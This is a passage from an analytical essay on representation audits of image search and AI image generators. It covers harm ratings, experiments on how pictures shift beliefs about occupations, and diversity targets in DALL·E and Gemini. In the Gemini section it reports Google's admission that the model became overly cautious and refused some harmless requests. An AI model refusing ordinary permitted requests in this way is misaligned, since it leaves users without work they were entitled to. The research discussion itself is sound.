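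A bigger problem with deriving a scoring weight from the ratings is that whether the two directions differ depends on which reports are counted. If all reports count equally, Study 4 gives no reason to penalise one direction more than the other. Reinforcing errors are rated 0.23 points worse if the wearable objects are left out, and 0.25 points worse if only women's answers count. The decision about which reports to discount comes from a moral view about gender norms, not from the ratings.

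Auditors can still use reports of harm after deciding on moral grounds which kinds of harm count. An auditor might hold, for example, that women have a claim not to be repeatedly cast as homemakers, but that nobody has a claim to be spared the sight of a man breaking a gender norm. The auditor could then use ratings to estimate which errors women find most demeaning, and roughly by how much. The auditor would have to defend the principle without relying on the ratings and apply it to everyone, including women who object to lipstick on men.

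### From objects to occupations

Wang and colleagues' findings apply only partly to representation audits. Their experiments used only tasks with a correct answer, and a request for a picture of an engineer has none. Mislabeling a photograph also misdescribes a real person, which generating a picture of an imaginary engineer does not do. Finally, participants judged individual mistakes, whereas an audit measures the share of each gender across many pictures.

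The finding that women and men can disagree about which errors are worse seems more likely to apply to occupations, as does the warning against assuming that every gender difference is a stereotype. Occupations are probably more like ovens than lipstick, since they concern what people do and not how they look. If so, women would mind portrayals more when they reinforce stereotypes, and men would be indifferent. But this is a guess, and no one seems to have independently replicated the experiments, with either objects or jobs.

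Two newer studies asked people directly about occupational pictures, but measured preferences rather than harm. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, showed 719 Americans AI-generated images of ten people in one of six roles, such as chief executive, firefighter or nurse. The number of women in the images ranged from zero to ten, and participants chose the image they found appropriate. They had also estimated the real share of women in the role, with unrelated questions included to disguise the purpose.

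On average, people chose shares close to those they believed to be real, and neither their gender nor their score on a scale of sexist attitudes made a significant difference. This makes it harder to dismiss a preference for realistic pictures as prejudice. But people's beliefs about the real shares can differ noticeably from the labour benchmark.

Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. They estimated that 20% of chief executives were women and preferred pictures with about 34%, nearly halfway to an even split. For this job, 64% wanted fewer men than they thought there really were. For firefighters, only 28% wanted fewer men than they had estimated, while 37% wanted more. Some of these mismatches may be slips of memory, since many were only ten percentage points. Even so, people who reject a 50:50 rule for every job may welcome a counter-stereotypical deviation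 in some jobs.

The wording of the question seems to matter too. Only 5% of the responses in that study fitted a preference for equal shares, but 32.4% of the 525 Americans surveyed in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) chose equal shares from a list of policies for image generators. Another 44% chose accuracy, and 18.3% said that it didn't matter. People may favour equal shares more as a general principle than when they judge a picture of ten firefighters.

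Only 4% chose the policy of showing more women than men to reduce inequality, so overshoot has little support as a general aim. Women found equal shares more acceptable than men did, while men were more accepting of accurate or exaggerated shares. Women most often chose equal shares after viewing balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures, but mostly chose accuracy after seeing only neutral objects. Men mostly chose accuracy in every group. Because women's preferences shifted after a few minutes of viewing pictures, they are a weak basis for a permanent scoring weight.

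Richter and colleagues acknowledge that preferences don't settle what is ethical. They suggest that developers who depart from users' expectations should say so and explain the values behind the decision.

### Race, age and other groups

Results about gender may not hold for other groups. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that researchers should justify each use of a discrimination measure on a new kind of identity. One of her examples is a benchmark that applied stereotypes about particular groups to every group. It is a familiar stereotype that women should not be in science and engineering, but the benchmark also counted the same claim about Asian people as a stereotype, even though that claim may contradict a stereotype about them.

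The direction of a deviation can also mean different things within a single audit. Van der Linden and colleagues found that all four of their models depicted housekeepers as almost exclusively Hispanic, which they regard as clearly harmful because it echoes a link between Hispanic people and low-status work. They thought the surplus of women in high-status professions could be seen as aspirational. Both results differ greatly from labour statistics, and the researchers conclude that the size of a difference can't establish that it is harmful.

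*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent set of harm ratings. The researchers had 23 language models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages, and identified 1,580 pairs of characteristics that appeared together unusually often. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom judged whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. About 15% of the pairs counted as harmful, including the one linking women with administrative jobs. The panel didn't compare these with pairs that violate stereotypes, so the study can't show which kind people find more harmful.

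Its method would also hide a split like the one in Study 4. About eight people rated each pair, and a pair counted as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately recruited from one country because groups with opposing views would "dilute" the signal. Wang and colleagues instead see disagreement as a reason to look more closely at who objects and why.

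Replacing the panel with a language model would change the weights again. The same 23 models rated the associations about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, by 0.12 points on the five-point scale, and those about age, religion, income and several other characteristics as less harmful, by 0.13 to 0.31 points.

### What an auditor could defend

The harm ratings do not support giving credit for counter-stereotypical results. Credit needs evidence of a benefit, such as a change in what viewers believe, and Study 3a was not designed to detect a benefit from pictures of people at work, whether accurate or invented.

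Unequal penalties are easier to defend, but the ratings don't give a stable weight for them. One way to choose the weight is to divide the extra harm of a reinforcing error by the extra harm of a violating error, with both measured against a neutral error. Women's answers give a weight of about 3.2 in Study 3b and about 1.6 in Study 4. Men's answers give about 0.5 in both, which would make violating errors the more serious kind. All participants' answers combined give about 0.9 in Study 4. These ratios are rough, because small changes in the ratings would change them a lot. Wang and colleagues describe assigning different penalties to errors as a simplified reading of their findings, but a possible starting point.

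Penalizing all errors equally, with no credit for counter-stereotypical ones, amounts to choosing a weight of 1. That choice also needs a reason, and it doesn't reflect women's consistent view that errors reinforcing stereotypes are worse.

Reporting stereotypical and counter-stereotypical deviations separately depends least on this evidence. An auditor can also explain how each occupation was classified as stereotyped and give any harm ratings for women and men separately. An auditor who needs a single score could then state whose reports determined the weight and which were discounted, and show whether a different choice would change the ranking.

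## Whether showing more women than work in a job changes beliefs

The most common reason for giving credit is that pictures of women engineers may do some good, but harm ratings leave this out. On this view, a girl who sees more women engineers will come to believe that many engineers are women, or at least that women belong in engineering, and may then choose to study it. An employer who sees the same pictures may become more willing to hire her. Any of these steps could fail, but audits often assume the first, that seeing the pictures changes beliefs. Leppälampi and colleagues, for instance, write that AI-generated media can affect people's perceptions of the world and so reinforce harmful stereotypes, but they measured only the images and not their effect on viewers.

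Direction credit also needs evidence that pictures do more good when they overstate the share of women in a job than when they match it. If people react badly to pages with too few women, that supports matching the labour benchmark, but it doesn't show that 50 women among 100 civil engineers would be better for viewers than 22.

Correlations between pictures and beliefs can't show whether pictures change beliefs, because beliefs also influence which pictures people take and publish. López Martín, Cao and Banaji (2019), in *Gender Distributions in Google Image Search Results*, found that the share of women in search results reflects both people's beliefs and actual statistics. Experiments provide better evidence because researchers decide who sees which pictures.

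### Seven per cent of an estimate

Kay and colleagues ran such an experiment at the end of their 2015 paper. They asked American online workers what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. To disguise the purpose, they also asked about each job's prestige, typical education and growth. Two weeks later, the same people saw eight pictures for a job, then answered the questions again on the next screen.

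The researchers made the pages by reordering real Google results. Some pages had equal numbers of women and men, and some matched the gender shares in the workforce or in Google's own results. Others reversed those shares or showed only one gender. Many pages therefore showed a larger share of women than the workforce did, and some showed more than 50% women.

The workforce figures accounted for about 72% of the variation in people's first estimates (R² = 0.717), so participants mostly knew which jobs have more women than others. But R² can be high even when estimates are consistently wrong, and could still be 1 if people guessed ten points too low for every job.

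The researchers then predicted each person's second estimate from the first estimate and the share of women on the page:

*second estimate* = 0.074 + 0.803 × *first estimate* + 0.070 × *share shown*

All three quantities are proportions between 0 and 1. The paper's best-known result, that search results shift estimates by about 7%, comes from the last coefficient. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a later study of image search, also states it this way. Readers could easily take this to mean that the pictures moved people's estimates by seven percentage points.

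But the 7% is the weight on the share of women shown, so an estimate would differ by seven points only between a page with no women and a page with only women. Showing four women in the eight pictures instead of two, which is roughly the difference between an even split and an accurate page of civil engineers, would raise the estimate by less than two points. The table shows the equation's predictions for two people, one who first estimated that women made up 22% of the people in a job and one who estimated 89%.

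| First estimate | No women shown | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 25.1 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| 89% | 78.9 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 85.9 |

The first person's estimate rises to 25% even after a page with no women, probably because guesses are noisy. Someone who guesses very low the first time will tend to guess closer to the middle the second time, whatever the pictures show. The effect of the pictures is therefore the difference between the columns, not the full 6.6-point rise from before to after an even page.

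The effect is statistically significant but imprecise. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points for going from no women to all women, and about half a point to three points for going from two women to four.

The equation also assumes that every additional woman has the same effect, so it can't show whether pages with more than 50% women work better than pages that stop at 50%, or whether viewers start to distrust them. The experiment included overshoot, but the published result doesn't separate its effect from that of smaller changes.

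*Finding the white male* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2024) reports an effect in the same direction. In two online experiments, political image search results biased by gender and race lowered people's estimates of how many politicians belong to the under-represented groups. This supports the claim that pictures change beliefs, but the bias was toward too few women, the opposite of the error that direction credit rewards.

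Kay and colleagues suggest that small effects might build up. They draw on cultivation theory, from television research, which holds that long exposure to the world on screen changes what viewers believe about the real one. If each page closed 7% of the gap between a person's belief and the share of women shown, and nothing else changed that belief, someone who started at 22% and kept seeing pages with 50% women would reach about 36% after ten pages. That would be a large change, but the experiment showed people only one page per job and asked them about the job straight away. In ordinary life, colleagues, news and other pictures would presumably move the belief back toward the actual share of women in the job.

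### Viewers pick the stereotype

Another experiment in the same paper used these pages to test which pictures people prefer. Participants chose one of the eight pictures to illustrate the job in an imaginary business presentation, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the page matched the search.

Participants tended to choose a picture of the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation. The coefficient implies that the odds of choosing a picture were about twice as high when the gender shown made up 90% of the occupation as when it made up 10%. Women and men chose similarly, and neither group favoured one gender across all jobs.

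Ratings followed the same pattern, with people preferring pages that showed more of a job's majority gender. For a job that is 22% women, the coefficients imply that raising the share shown from 22% to 50% cuts the odds of a higher rating by about a quarter. For a job that is 89% women, lowering the share to 50% cuts them by about three-fifths. These figures are for women who took part; the men's ratings didn't differ significantly. Showing equal numbers of men and women for every job would apparently hurt a search engine's ratings more for jobs like nursing than for jobs like engineering.

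The selection result matters for beliefs because an audience sees the pictures people choose for a presentation. If many people each chose one picture from a results page split evenly between men and women, for a job that is 90% male, roughly two-thirds of the pictures they chose would show men. Their audiences would see a less balanced set than the search engine supplied.

Some of the resistance may be to the pictures themselves. Earlier in the paper, raters judged pictures that matched a job's majority gender to be more professional, competent and trustworthy. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other pictures were worse or whether raters marked them down for breaking the stereotype. When they controlled for these ratings in the selection experiment, gender still mattered, but participants were also more likely to select pictures that looked competent and less likely to select ones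 that looked weird. A platform that wants people to use its pictures of women engineers therefore has a reason to improve those pictures as well as add more.

### Jobs that nobody knows

Pictures affect beliefs much more when viewers know almost nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, chose four occupations that few Americans could describe: chandler (a candle maker or dealer), draper (a cloth seller), peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter).

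The researchers took the gender ratios for their pages from Google searches for the word "person", run in the main language of 52 countries. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium. Their share tended to be higher in countries with greater gender inequality on a standard index.

In the first experiment, 130 Americans saw mock search pages for the four jobs. Each page showed either 90% men or equal numbers of women and men. Before and after seeing the page, participants said whether a woman or a man was more likely to do the job. They then said who was more likely to be hired, and chose between a female and a male candidate based on their pictures.

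The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured a woman. The two figures for typical workers after viewing come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its test statistics.

| Question | Page with 90% men | Page with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to do the job, before viewing | 36 | 39 |
| More likely to do the job, after viewing | 31 | 58 |
| More likely to be hired | 27 | 56 |
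| Participant's own choice of candidate | 39 | 64 |

Participants chose the woman 64% of the time after seeing the equal page and 39% of the time after seeing the mostly male page. The difference of about 25 percentage points is large for a single page of pictures. But choices were further from an even split after the equal page (14 points) than after the mostly male page (11 points). The result is good evidence that pictures can raise the number of women chosen, but not that equal pictures lead to equal choices.

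The study had no group that chose a candidate without first seeing a page. Some of the preference for women after the equal page may have come from the particular candidate photographs, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Neither would easily explain why choices differed after the two kinds of page, unless participants, who each saw both kinds, reacted to the contrast.

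Two further experiments compared pages showing 90% men with pages showing 70% women. In the first, which had 137 participants, the mostly female page made people about 32 points more likely to think the worker was a woman, while the mostly male page made them about 11 points more likely to think the worker was a man. The first effect is about three times the second, although the paper calls them symmetrical. Participants had already assumed that the worker was probably a man, so the mostly male page gave them little reason to change their answer.

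The second of these experiments, with 128 participants, also asked people to choose a candidate. They picked the woman about 33 points more often after the mostly female page than after the mostly male one. The difference in the earlier experiment was 25 points, which suggests that raising the share of women from 50% to 70% has some further effect, although the two experiments had different participants. Vlasceanu and Amodio say that decisions after the mostly female pages strongly favoured women. Someone who wants employers to treat candidates equally would count that as a drawback of overshoot.

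These experiments provide the best support for the link between pictures and choices. In a statistical analysis of the first experiment, participants' idea of who typically does the job accounted for about two-thirds of the effect on hiring. But the researchers didn't vary that idea separately. Participants who had just said that perukers are usually women may have picked the woman partly to be consistent.

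Vlasceanu and Amodio deliberately used unfamiliar occupations to remove the influence of earlier knowledge, so their results are hard to apply to engineers and nurses. In Kay and colleagues' experiment, that knowledge had more than ten times as much influence as the pictures. The questions also differed. Participants in the hiring experiments had to name one gender, so someone whose estimate moved from 48% to 52% women would switch from one answer to the other. On a percentage scale, the same change would be four points.

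It is also sensible to learn about a job you have never heard of from a page of search results. If half the wigmakers in the pictures are women and you have no other information, "about half" is a reasonable guess, so participants who followed the pictures weren't necessarily irrational or prejudiced. But counter-stereotypical deviations are more misleading in obscure jobs than in familiar ones, because viewers have less knowledge to correct them with.

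The participants saw only two faces and a job title. An employer would normally also see the candidates' qualifications and experience, and would usually be familiar with the occupation. Only a field experiment with real applications could show how much of the 25 points remains when the candidates' records differ.

### Searching for pictures or for text

*Online images amplify gender bias* used familiar jobs and gave people a more natural task. In March 2022, the researchers recruited 450 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population, and 423 completed the study. Participants in two groups each looked up 22 occupations from a list of 54, which included astronaut, poet, programmer and social worker. One group uploaded a picture from Google Images for each job, and the other uploaded a written description from Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples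 and guitars.

Participants then rated each job on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The researchers compared the absolute values of these ratings, so −0.4 counted the same as 0.4. The average was 0.06 higher in the picture group than in either of the other groups. If the ends of the scale stand for all women and all men, 0.06 equals three percentage points in the share of women.

Ratings for some jobs shifted much more. The average rating for "model", for example, was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. The written descriptions had almost no effect on average, as the text and control groups differed by only 0.001. Many descriptions of a worker don't mention gender, whereas a photograph of a person nearly always suggests one.

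The pictures that people uploaded were 0.42 more strongly gendered than the texts, on the same kind of scale, and the resulting ratings were 0.06 stronger. By this rough measure, about a seventh of the difference carried over to people's stated beliefs, which is twice the weight in Kay and colleagues' equation but still small. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because participants here searched for and chose their own pictures instead of glancing at a page.

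The researchers didn't vary the share of women; they compared pictures with text and left each search's results as Google returned them. No group saw pages where the share of women was systematically higher than in the workforce, so the experiment can't show whether counter-stereotypical pictures would weaken people's associations. As one would expect, the hiring experiments suggest that the effect can work both ways, at least for unknown jobs.

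The participants' freedom to choose also complicates a supporting result, the strong correlation across occupations between the gender of the uploads and the ratings (r = 0.79). Someone who already thinks of programmers as men may look through a mixed page and pick a man, as people did in the business-presentation task. That would produce a correlation even if seeing the pictures didn't change anyone's beliefs. The comparison between the groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to pictures or text at random. Douglas Guilbeault, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the exact mechanism "is hard to pinpoint".

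### A feeling of belonging

Pictures could affect someone's choices without changing their view of the facts. A student may know that most engineers are men and still find engineering more inviting after seeing pictures of women engineers. This may be the most promising defence of direction credit, because it doesn't require anyone to believe a false number.

*An Image of Society* audited search results and found too few women. It also found that people of colour made up 16% of the results for a job where they hold 22% of the posts. In the paper's second study, people saw search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then gave their impressions of the occupation and said whether they would belong in it. The gender and racial makeup of the results affected their answers, as did their own gender and race.

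Danaë Metaxa, the paper's lead author, said in a 2021 Stanford HAI interview that women and people of colour were more likely to feel alienated when people like them were under-represented. Metaxa also described an earlier experiment in which the visual design of a computer science course's web page could, alone, reduce women's interest in taking the course and their confidence that they would succeed in it.

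These results give platforms a reason not to show too few women, but less guidance about how many to show. The feeling of alienation could disappear once the pictures match the workforce, or it could keep falling until women are half the people shown or more. For a job with 20% women, the first possibility supports showing 20% women and the second supports showing at least half. Matching the workforce and showing equal numbers also differ for jobs that are mostly female, where an accurate page might put men off and a balanced one might attract them.

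People may also feel that they belong in a job without pursuing it. To show that the pictures affect careers, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see whether the pictures changed which courses they took or which jobs they applied for, and none of the experiments on search results described here did that.

### How long an effect lasts

Most of these measurements were taken within minutes of people seeing the pictures. The main exception is the picture-and-text experiment, which ended with an implicit association test. In this test, people sort words as fast as they can, and researchers compare their speed when words for men share a key with science words and words for women share a key with liberal-arts words against their speed when the pairings are reversed. A larger gap counts as a stronger implicit bias.

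The picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group, by 0.11 on a scale that adjusts for how much each person's reactions vary. The picture group didn't differ significantly from the text group. When participants took the test again three days later, only the picture group still showed a significantly stronger bias than the control group. The researchers call the implicit results "suggestive" because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and the scores had varied between their own studies. They put more weight on a separate measure, what participants said openly about the jobs.

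Older research on race tried to weaken implicit bias with counter-stereotypical examples. In *On the Malleability of Automatic Attitudes* (2001), Dasgupta and Greenwald showed people pictures of admired Black Americans and disliked white Americans. Participants' automatic preference for white people fell and was still lower a day later, but their stated attitudes didn't change. Joy-Gaba and Nosek tested the same approach with far larger samples in *The Surprisingly Limited Malleability of Implicit Racial Evaluations* (2010) and found a much smaller effect.

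The most discouraging evidence comes from *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (2016), in which Lai, Skinner and colleagues tested nine methods on more than 6,000 participants. All nine reduced implicit bias immediately, but none had a detectable effect after several hours to several days.

It is uncertain how far this applies to women engineers, because the studies concerned feelings about racial groups, while an audit of occupations concerns beliefs about who does a job. A person can also correct a factual belief once and remember the correction. But the studies do show that an effect measured just after people see the pictures can vanish within days, so a five-minute experiment is weak evidence for a permanent scoring rule.

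Repeated exposure might have a larger effect, and users of search engines and chatbots get plenty of it. But they get it from many sources, so a platform that raised the share of women in its pictures of engineers would supply only some of the pictures its users see. None of the experiments above measured the combined effect over months or years.

Research on role models is closer to the subject because it concerns girls, women and careers. Olsson and Martiny reviewed it in *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls' and Women's Gender Stereotypes...* (2018) and found that results varied between studies. A role model is usually a particular person, such as a parent, teacher or leader, and a girl can learn how that person entered the profession and perhaps ask for advice. She can't do either with an anonymous woman in a hard hat on a results page, so success with role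 models may not carry over to pictures.

A photograph of a woman engineer is evidence that such women exist, even if a search engine shows them more often than their numbers warrant, but a generated picture isn't. A viewer who knows a picture was generated therefore has less reason to learn from it. Some viewers may forget where a picture came from, or never know. The experiments on search results can't settle how generated pictures affect beliefs, since they all took place before image generators were widely used. Sim and colleagues studied image generators, but they reported preferences about what a generator should show, not beliefs about who does a job.

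### What the pictures could cost

If pictures change beliefs, they can also change them for the worse. People who see women everywhere in pictures of a profession may conclude that it no longer discriminates.

Begeny, Ryan and colleagues give this worry some support in *In some professions, women have become well represented, yet gender bias persists* (2020). They studied veterinary medicine in Britain, where women outnumber men. Managers evaluated the same performance review of a vet, with either a man's or a woman's name on it. Those who believed women no longer face discrimination in the profession rated the man as more competent and recommended higher pay for him. Managers who thought discrimination continued didn't show this bias.

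The study covers only the last step in the objection's argument. Most British vets are in fact women, so that impression didn't come from a misleading picture. The researchers also didn't assign managers their beliefs, and people who deny discrimination may differ from others in many ways. To apply the result to pictures, one would have to show that overrepresenting women among engineers on screen makes people think engineering has become fair. That is plausible for someone who knows little about engineering, but much less so for someone who works in it.

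If showing 50% women instead of 25% moves people's estimates by less than two points, it is unlikely to persuade many of them that inequality is over, and equally unlikely to inspire many careers by changing those estimates. Defenders of direction credit who expect large benefits from changed beliefs should also expect a larger risk of false reassurance. The defence based on belonging partly avoids this problem, because a picture could make a profession feel welcoming without making it look equal.

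Viewers can also protect a stereotype by treating the people who break it as exceptions, which psychologists call subtyping. Someone might decide that a woman in a picture of a building site is a model, or unlike other women, and not change their idea of women or builders. The sexualised "construction workers" that Kay and colleagues found would make this easy. A varied group of women who look like ordinary workers would be harder to dismiss, yet both sets of images could earn the same direction credit.

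The remaining drawback is inaccuracy. By Kay and colleagues' equation, seeing four women among eight civil engineers instead of two raises a person's estimate of the percentage of women in the job by about 1.75 percentage points. If the estimate was right before, it is now slightly wrong. The error grows with the overshoot, and it could be far larger for an unfamiliar job.

But a counter-stereotypical picture can also correct an estimate that is too low. Richter and colleagues' participants thought that women were 20% of chief executives, compared with 31% in the labour figures that *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses. By the same equation, a page with 50% women would leave their estimates about 1.3 points higher than an accurate page would, a little closer to the truth. The benefit depends on what viewers already believe, which can't be inferred from the workforce share or an even split. An auditor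 who wants to give credit for improving beliefs would need to survey those beliefs for each job. The most useful picture would sometimes show a higher share of women than the workforce has, and sometimes the same share.

Wang and colleagues found no measurable change in beliefs after people saw a few mislabelled pictures of familiar objects. At the other extreme, the hiring experiments showed participants whole pages of pictures for jobs they had hardly heard of. Most occupations in representation audits are familiar, such as nurse, engineer and lawyer, so the small effects are probably the better guide to how much showing ten or twenty percentage points more women would change beliefs.

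## Diversity targets in image generators and the charge of falsification

Developers can make an image generator draw as many women engineers as they like. Some have deliberately made their pictures more diverse, and critics, including the United States government, have accused them of sacrificing accuracy. The accusation is plainly right about some pictures, such as those of racially mixed German soldiers in the Nazi era. It is much harder to apply to a picture of "an engineer", which could show anyone who does the job.

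### Where the target enters

A developer can change the user's request, the model, or the choice of which finished pictures to show. To change the request, software adds words before passing it to the model. For example, it might turn "an engineer" into "a female engineer" some of the time. If the model draws women for a share *p* of unaltered requests, and the software adds "female" to a share *q* of all requests, the share of women in the output is:

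*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*

If a model draws 3% women, altering about 20% of requests raises the share to 22%, which matches the share of women among American civil engineers. Altering about 48% produces an even split. The target is a number in the software, which the developer can change without retraining the model.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer generates batches of pictures, labels the people in them with a classifier, and adjusts the model until the labels match a chosen distribution. The classifier's errors carry over into the product. Pew Research Center gives the example of a classifier that recognises 93% of men but only 60% of women. If a developer stopped adjusting the model when that classifier labelled 50% of the people as women, about 81% of the people in the pictures would be women.

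In re-ranking, the developer generates extra pictures and shows a selection with the desired mix, without changing the request or the model. Kay and colleagues similarly reordered real search results for their experiments. This requires many extra pictures if the model rarely depicts women. At a rate of 3%, it takes 33 pictures on average to get one of a woman.

All three methods require the developer to choose a target, which could be the workforce's gender ratio, an even split or something in between. Users may never learn which one the developer chose.

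### Filters, firefighters and DALL·E 2

OpenAI's first correction for its image generator DALL·E 2 tried to make the model no more biased than it would have been without filtering of its training data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filtering had created or amplified the model's biases towards certain demographic groups, and the company used the prompt "a ceo" as its example. The benchmark was therefore the original collection of pictures, including any stereotypes it contained.

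OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the company later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and relied more on narrow ones, which reduced the model's bias against generating women. A developer who removes explicit pictures and makes no other adjustment may therefore lower the share of women in the output. In this case the developer's own safety work had distorted the output, although critics of diversity targets sometimes write as if the output without such targets were undistorted.

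In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The pictures would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Women are about half of the world's population but 8% of American firefighters, so a generator that matched the world's population would greatly overstate the share of women among American firefighters.

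OpenAI said that it applied the technique "at the system level" but didn't explain how it worked. As evidence of success, it reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that means 12 times the probability, at most about 8% had said so before, since the new figure can't exceed 100%. The result shows that users noticed a difference, but not how closely the images matched the world's population. A model can also overshoot such a target, as DALL·E 3 later did with surgeons, 82% of whom were women in Hammad and Sowah's audit.

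### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app made the best-known mistakes of this kind. MobileSyrup reported that the app drew racially diverse people when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white people to groups of American Founding Fathers. Google stopped the app from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the decision in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, including violent or sexually explicit pictures, and to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity, he wrote.

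Raghavan's reason was what users want, whereas OpenAI's was the makeup of the world's population. He gave no target shares and didn't say whether Google had altered requests, retrained the model or done both.

According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests altogether. A trigger like the one OpenAI described for DALL·E 2 could cause the first problem. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race or gender, so it would activate the trigger just as "a firefighter" would, even though the date and the army largely determine who could appear.

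As an immediate remedy, Google switched off the generation of pictures of people and promised extensive testing before restoring it. The post described no technical fix, but it said that users who ask for a specific type of person, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical context should get what they ask for. Google admitted inaccuracy where the prompt had a factual answer. It kept its aim of showing a range of people for open-ended prompts, such as a request for dog walkers, and didn't apologise for doing so.

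### The factual cost of a diversity instruction

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how such adjustments affect generated images of historical events. Their benchmark pairs each event with a group that took part in it, and contains 600 pairs for testing race and 156 for gender. They used GPT-4o to generate the events and then to label who took part, based on passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked a sample of 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

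The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion for pictures of each group, with and without an instruction to be diverse. A classifier then identified the race and gender of each face. The table shows the results for DALL·E 3 with one of the two instructions tested, which asked for pictures as if anyone could have the role regardless of gender, skin colour or race. The last column shows the results when a language model also reads relevant Wikipedia passages and writes the facts into the request.

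| Accuracy (%) | No instruction | Diversity instruction | Instruction plus retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which races are present | 64.9 | 56.4 | 69.5 |
| Which race is most common | 77.4 | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| Which genders are present | 78.4 | 69.7 | 79.3 |
| Which gender is most common | 82.8 | 81.3 | 85.9 |

The instruction made the pictures less accurate on every measure but hardly changed which gender was most common. It seems mostly to have added a few women or men to scenes that had none. The benchmark counts a gender as present if even one face has it, so one woman among twenty soldiers counts as the same error as ten women would.

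The pictures were also often wrong without the instruction. Some of those errors are labelling errors in the benchmark or the classifier. DALL·E 3 may also have been adding diversity anyway, since Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI's system was rewriting their prompts. If so, the first column already includes some of the loss of accuracy that they set out to measure.

Wan and colleagues report that the instructions increased the gap between the diversity shown and the real diversity by 181.66% on average, but this figure needs careful interpretation. It matches the average of a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for gender in the published DALL·E 3 results. The gender percentage is so large because the gap started at only 5.2 points and rose by 16. The gender results for the other instruction are identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four published measures, which looks like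 a copying error.

In the gender tests, 38.6% of cases became more diverse, and about two-thirds of those also became less accurate about who was present. The rest did not become less accurate, presumably because some groups really were mixed.

Telling the language model to reason step by step was less reliable than giving it retrieved facts. In some cases it correctly identified an event's participants as all men but still planned to include women because of the diversity instruction. Retrieved facts raised accuracy above the level without any diversity instruction, so a developer can keep a diversity target for generic prompts and still have the generator depict the Founding Fathers correctly.

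The same remedy, looking up the facts, can't settle what to draw for "an engineer". The system would find labour statistics, and if it followed them, it would adopt the labour benchmark without anyone having argued for it.

### Facts, values and requests that specify neither

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), which opens with Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis, draws a distinction that fits this problem. It divides tests of bias into three types. Descriptive tests concern the world as it is, normative tests concern what ought to happen, and correlation tests leave open which of these the answer should reflect. A request to complete "The woman worked as..." is a correlation test, and by the same reasoning so is a request for a picture of an engineer.

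The researchers argue that many developers treat any difference between groups as unfair, although some differences are factual or justified. For example, the American military draft applies only to men. Of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, 32 gave no credit for recognising such differences. A developer who optimised a model for those tests would have little reason to notice when groups should be treated differently.

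Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four descriptive and four normative. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. The main score covers the first half:

DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

Here *A* is the number of answers that pick the correct group, *B* the number that pick the wrong one and *C* the number that treat both the same. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0, and random guessing scores one-third. A companion score measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should, so a model can't do well by always distinguishing between them.

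In two of the sets, the same labour data leads to different kinds of question. The first, which racial group was over-represented among social and human service assistants in 2020, has a factual answer. The second, whether there should be more effort to increase a group's representation among management analysts, depends on values that the researchers state and others can reject. A model could answer the first from statistics and still favour change when answering the second, but an image generator has to combine the two in one picture.

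Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias could make models worse at recognising real differences. The tests used text, so they don't show how often image generators fail this way, but they suggest that Gemini's mistake wasn't limited to images. The researchers chose not to build any correlation tests because they considered such tasks too underspecified to have a right answer. On that view, no accuracy score can show that a generator drew too many women engineers unless the request or the auditor first supplies a standard.

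### What a picture of an engineer claims

A request for "an engineer" specifies no place, date or number. Some engineers are women, so a picture of one is accurate, and it doesn't obviously imply anything about how many there are. Nobody calls a textbook false because an engineer in one exercise is named Maria. On this view, only a set of pictures can mislead anyone about the share of women in a job.

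People who think over-representation is misleading can accept this and still object, because a developer chooses a rule for millions of pictures, not one. Someone who sees generated pictures of engineers on websites, slides and posters for years does see a set, and may take it as a rough guide to the profession without knowing that a company's setting produced it. The belief experiments suggest that the effect would be small for familiar jobs, but they tested single pages, not years of exposure.

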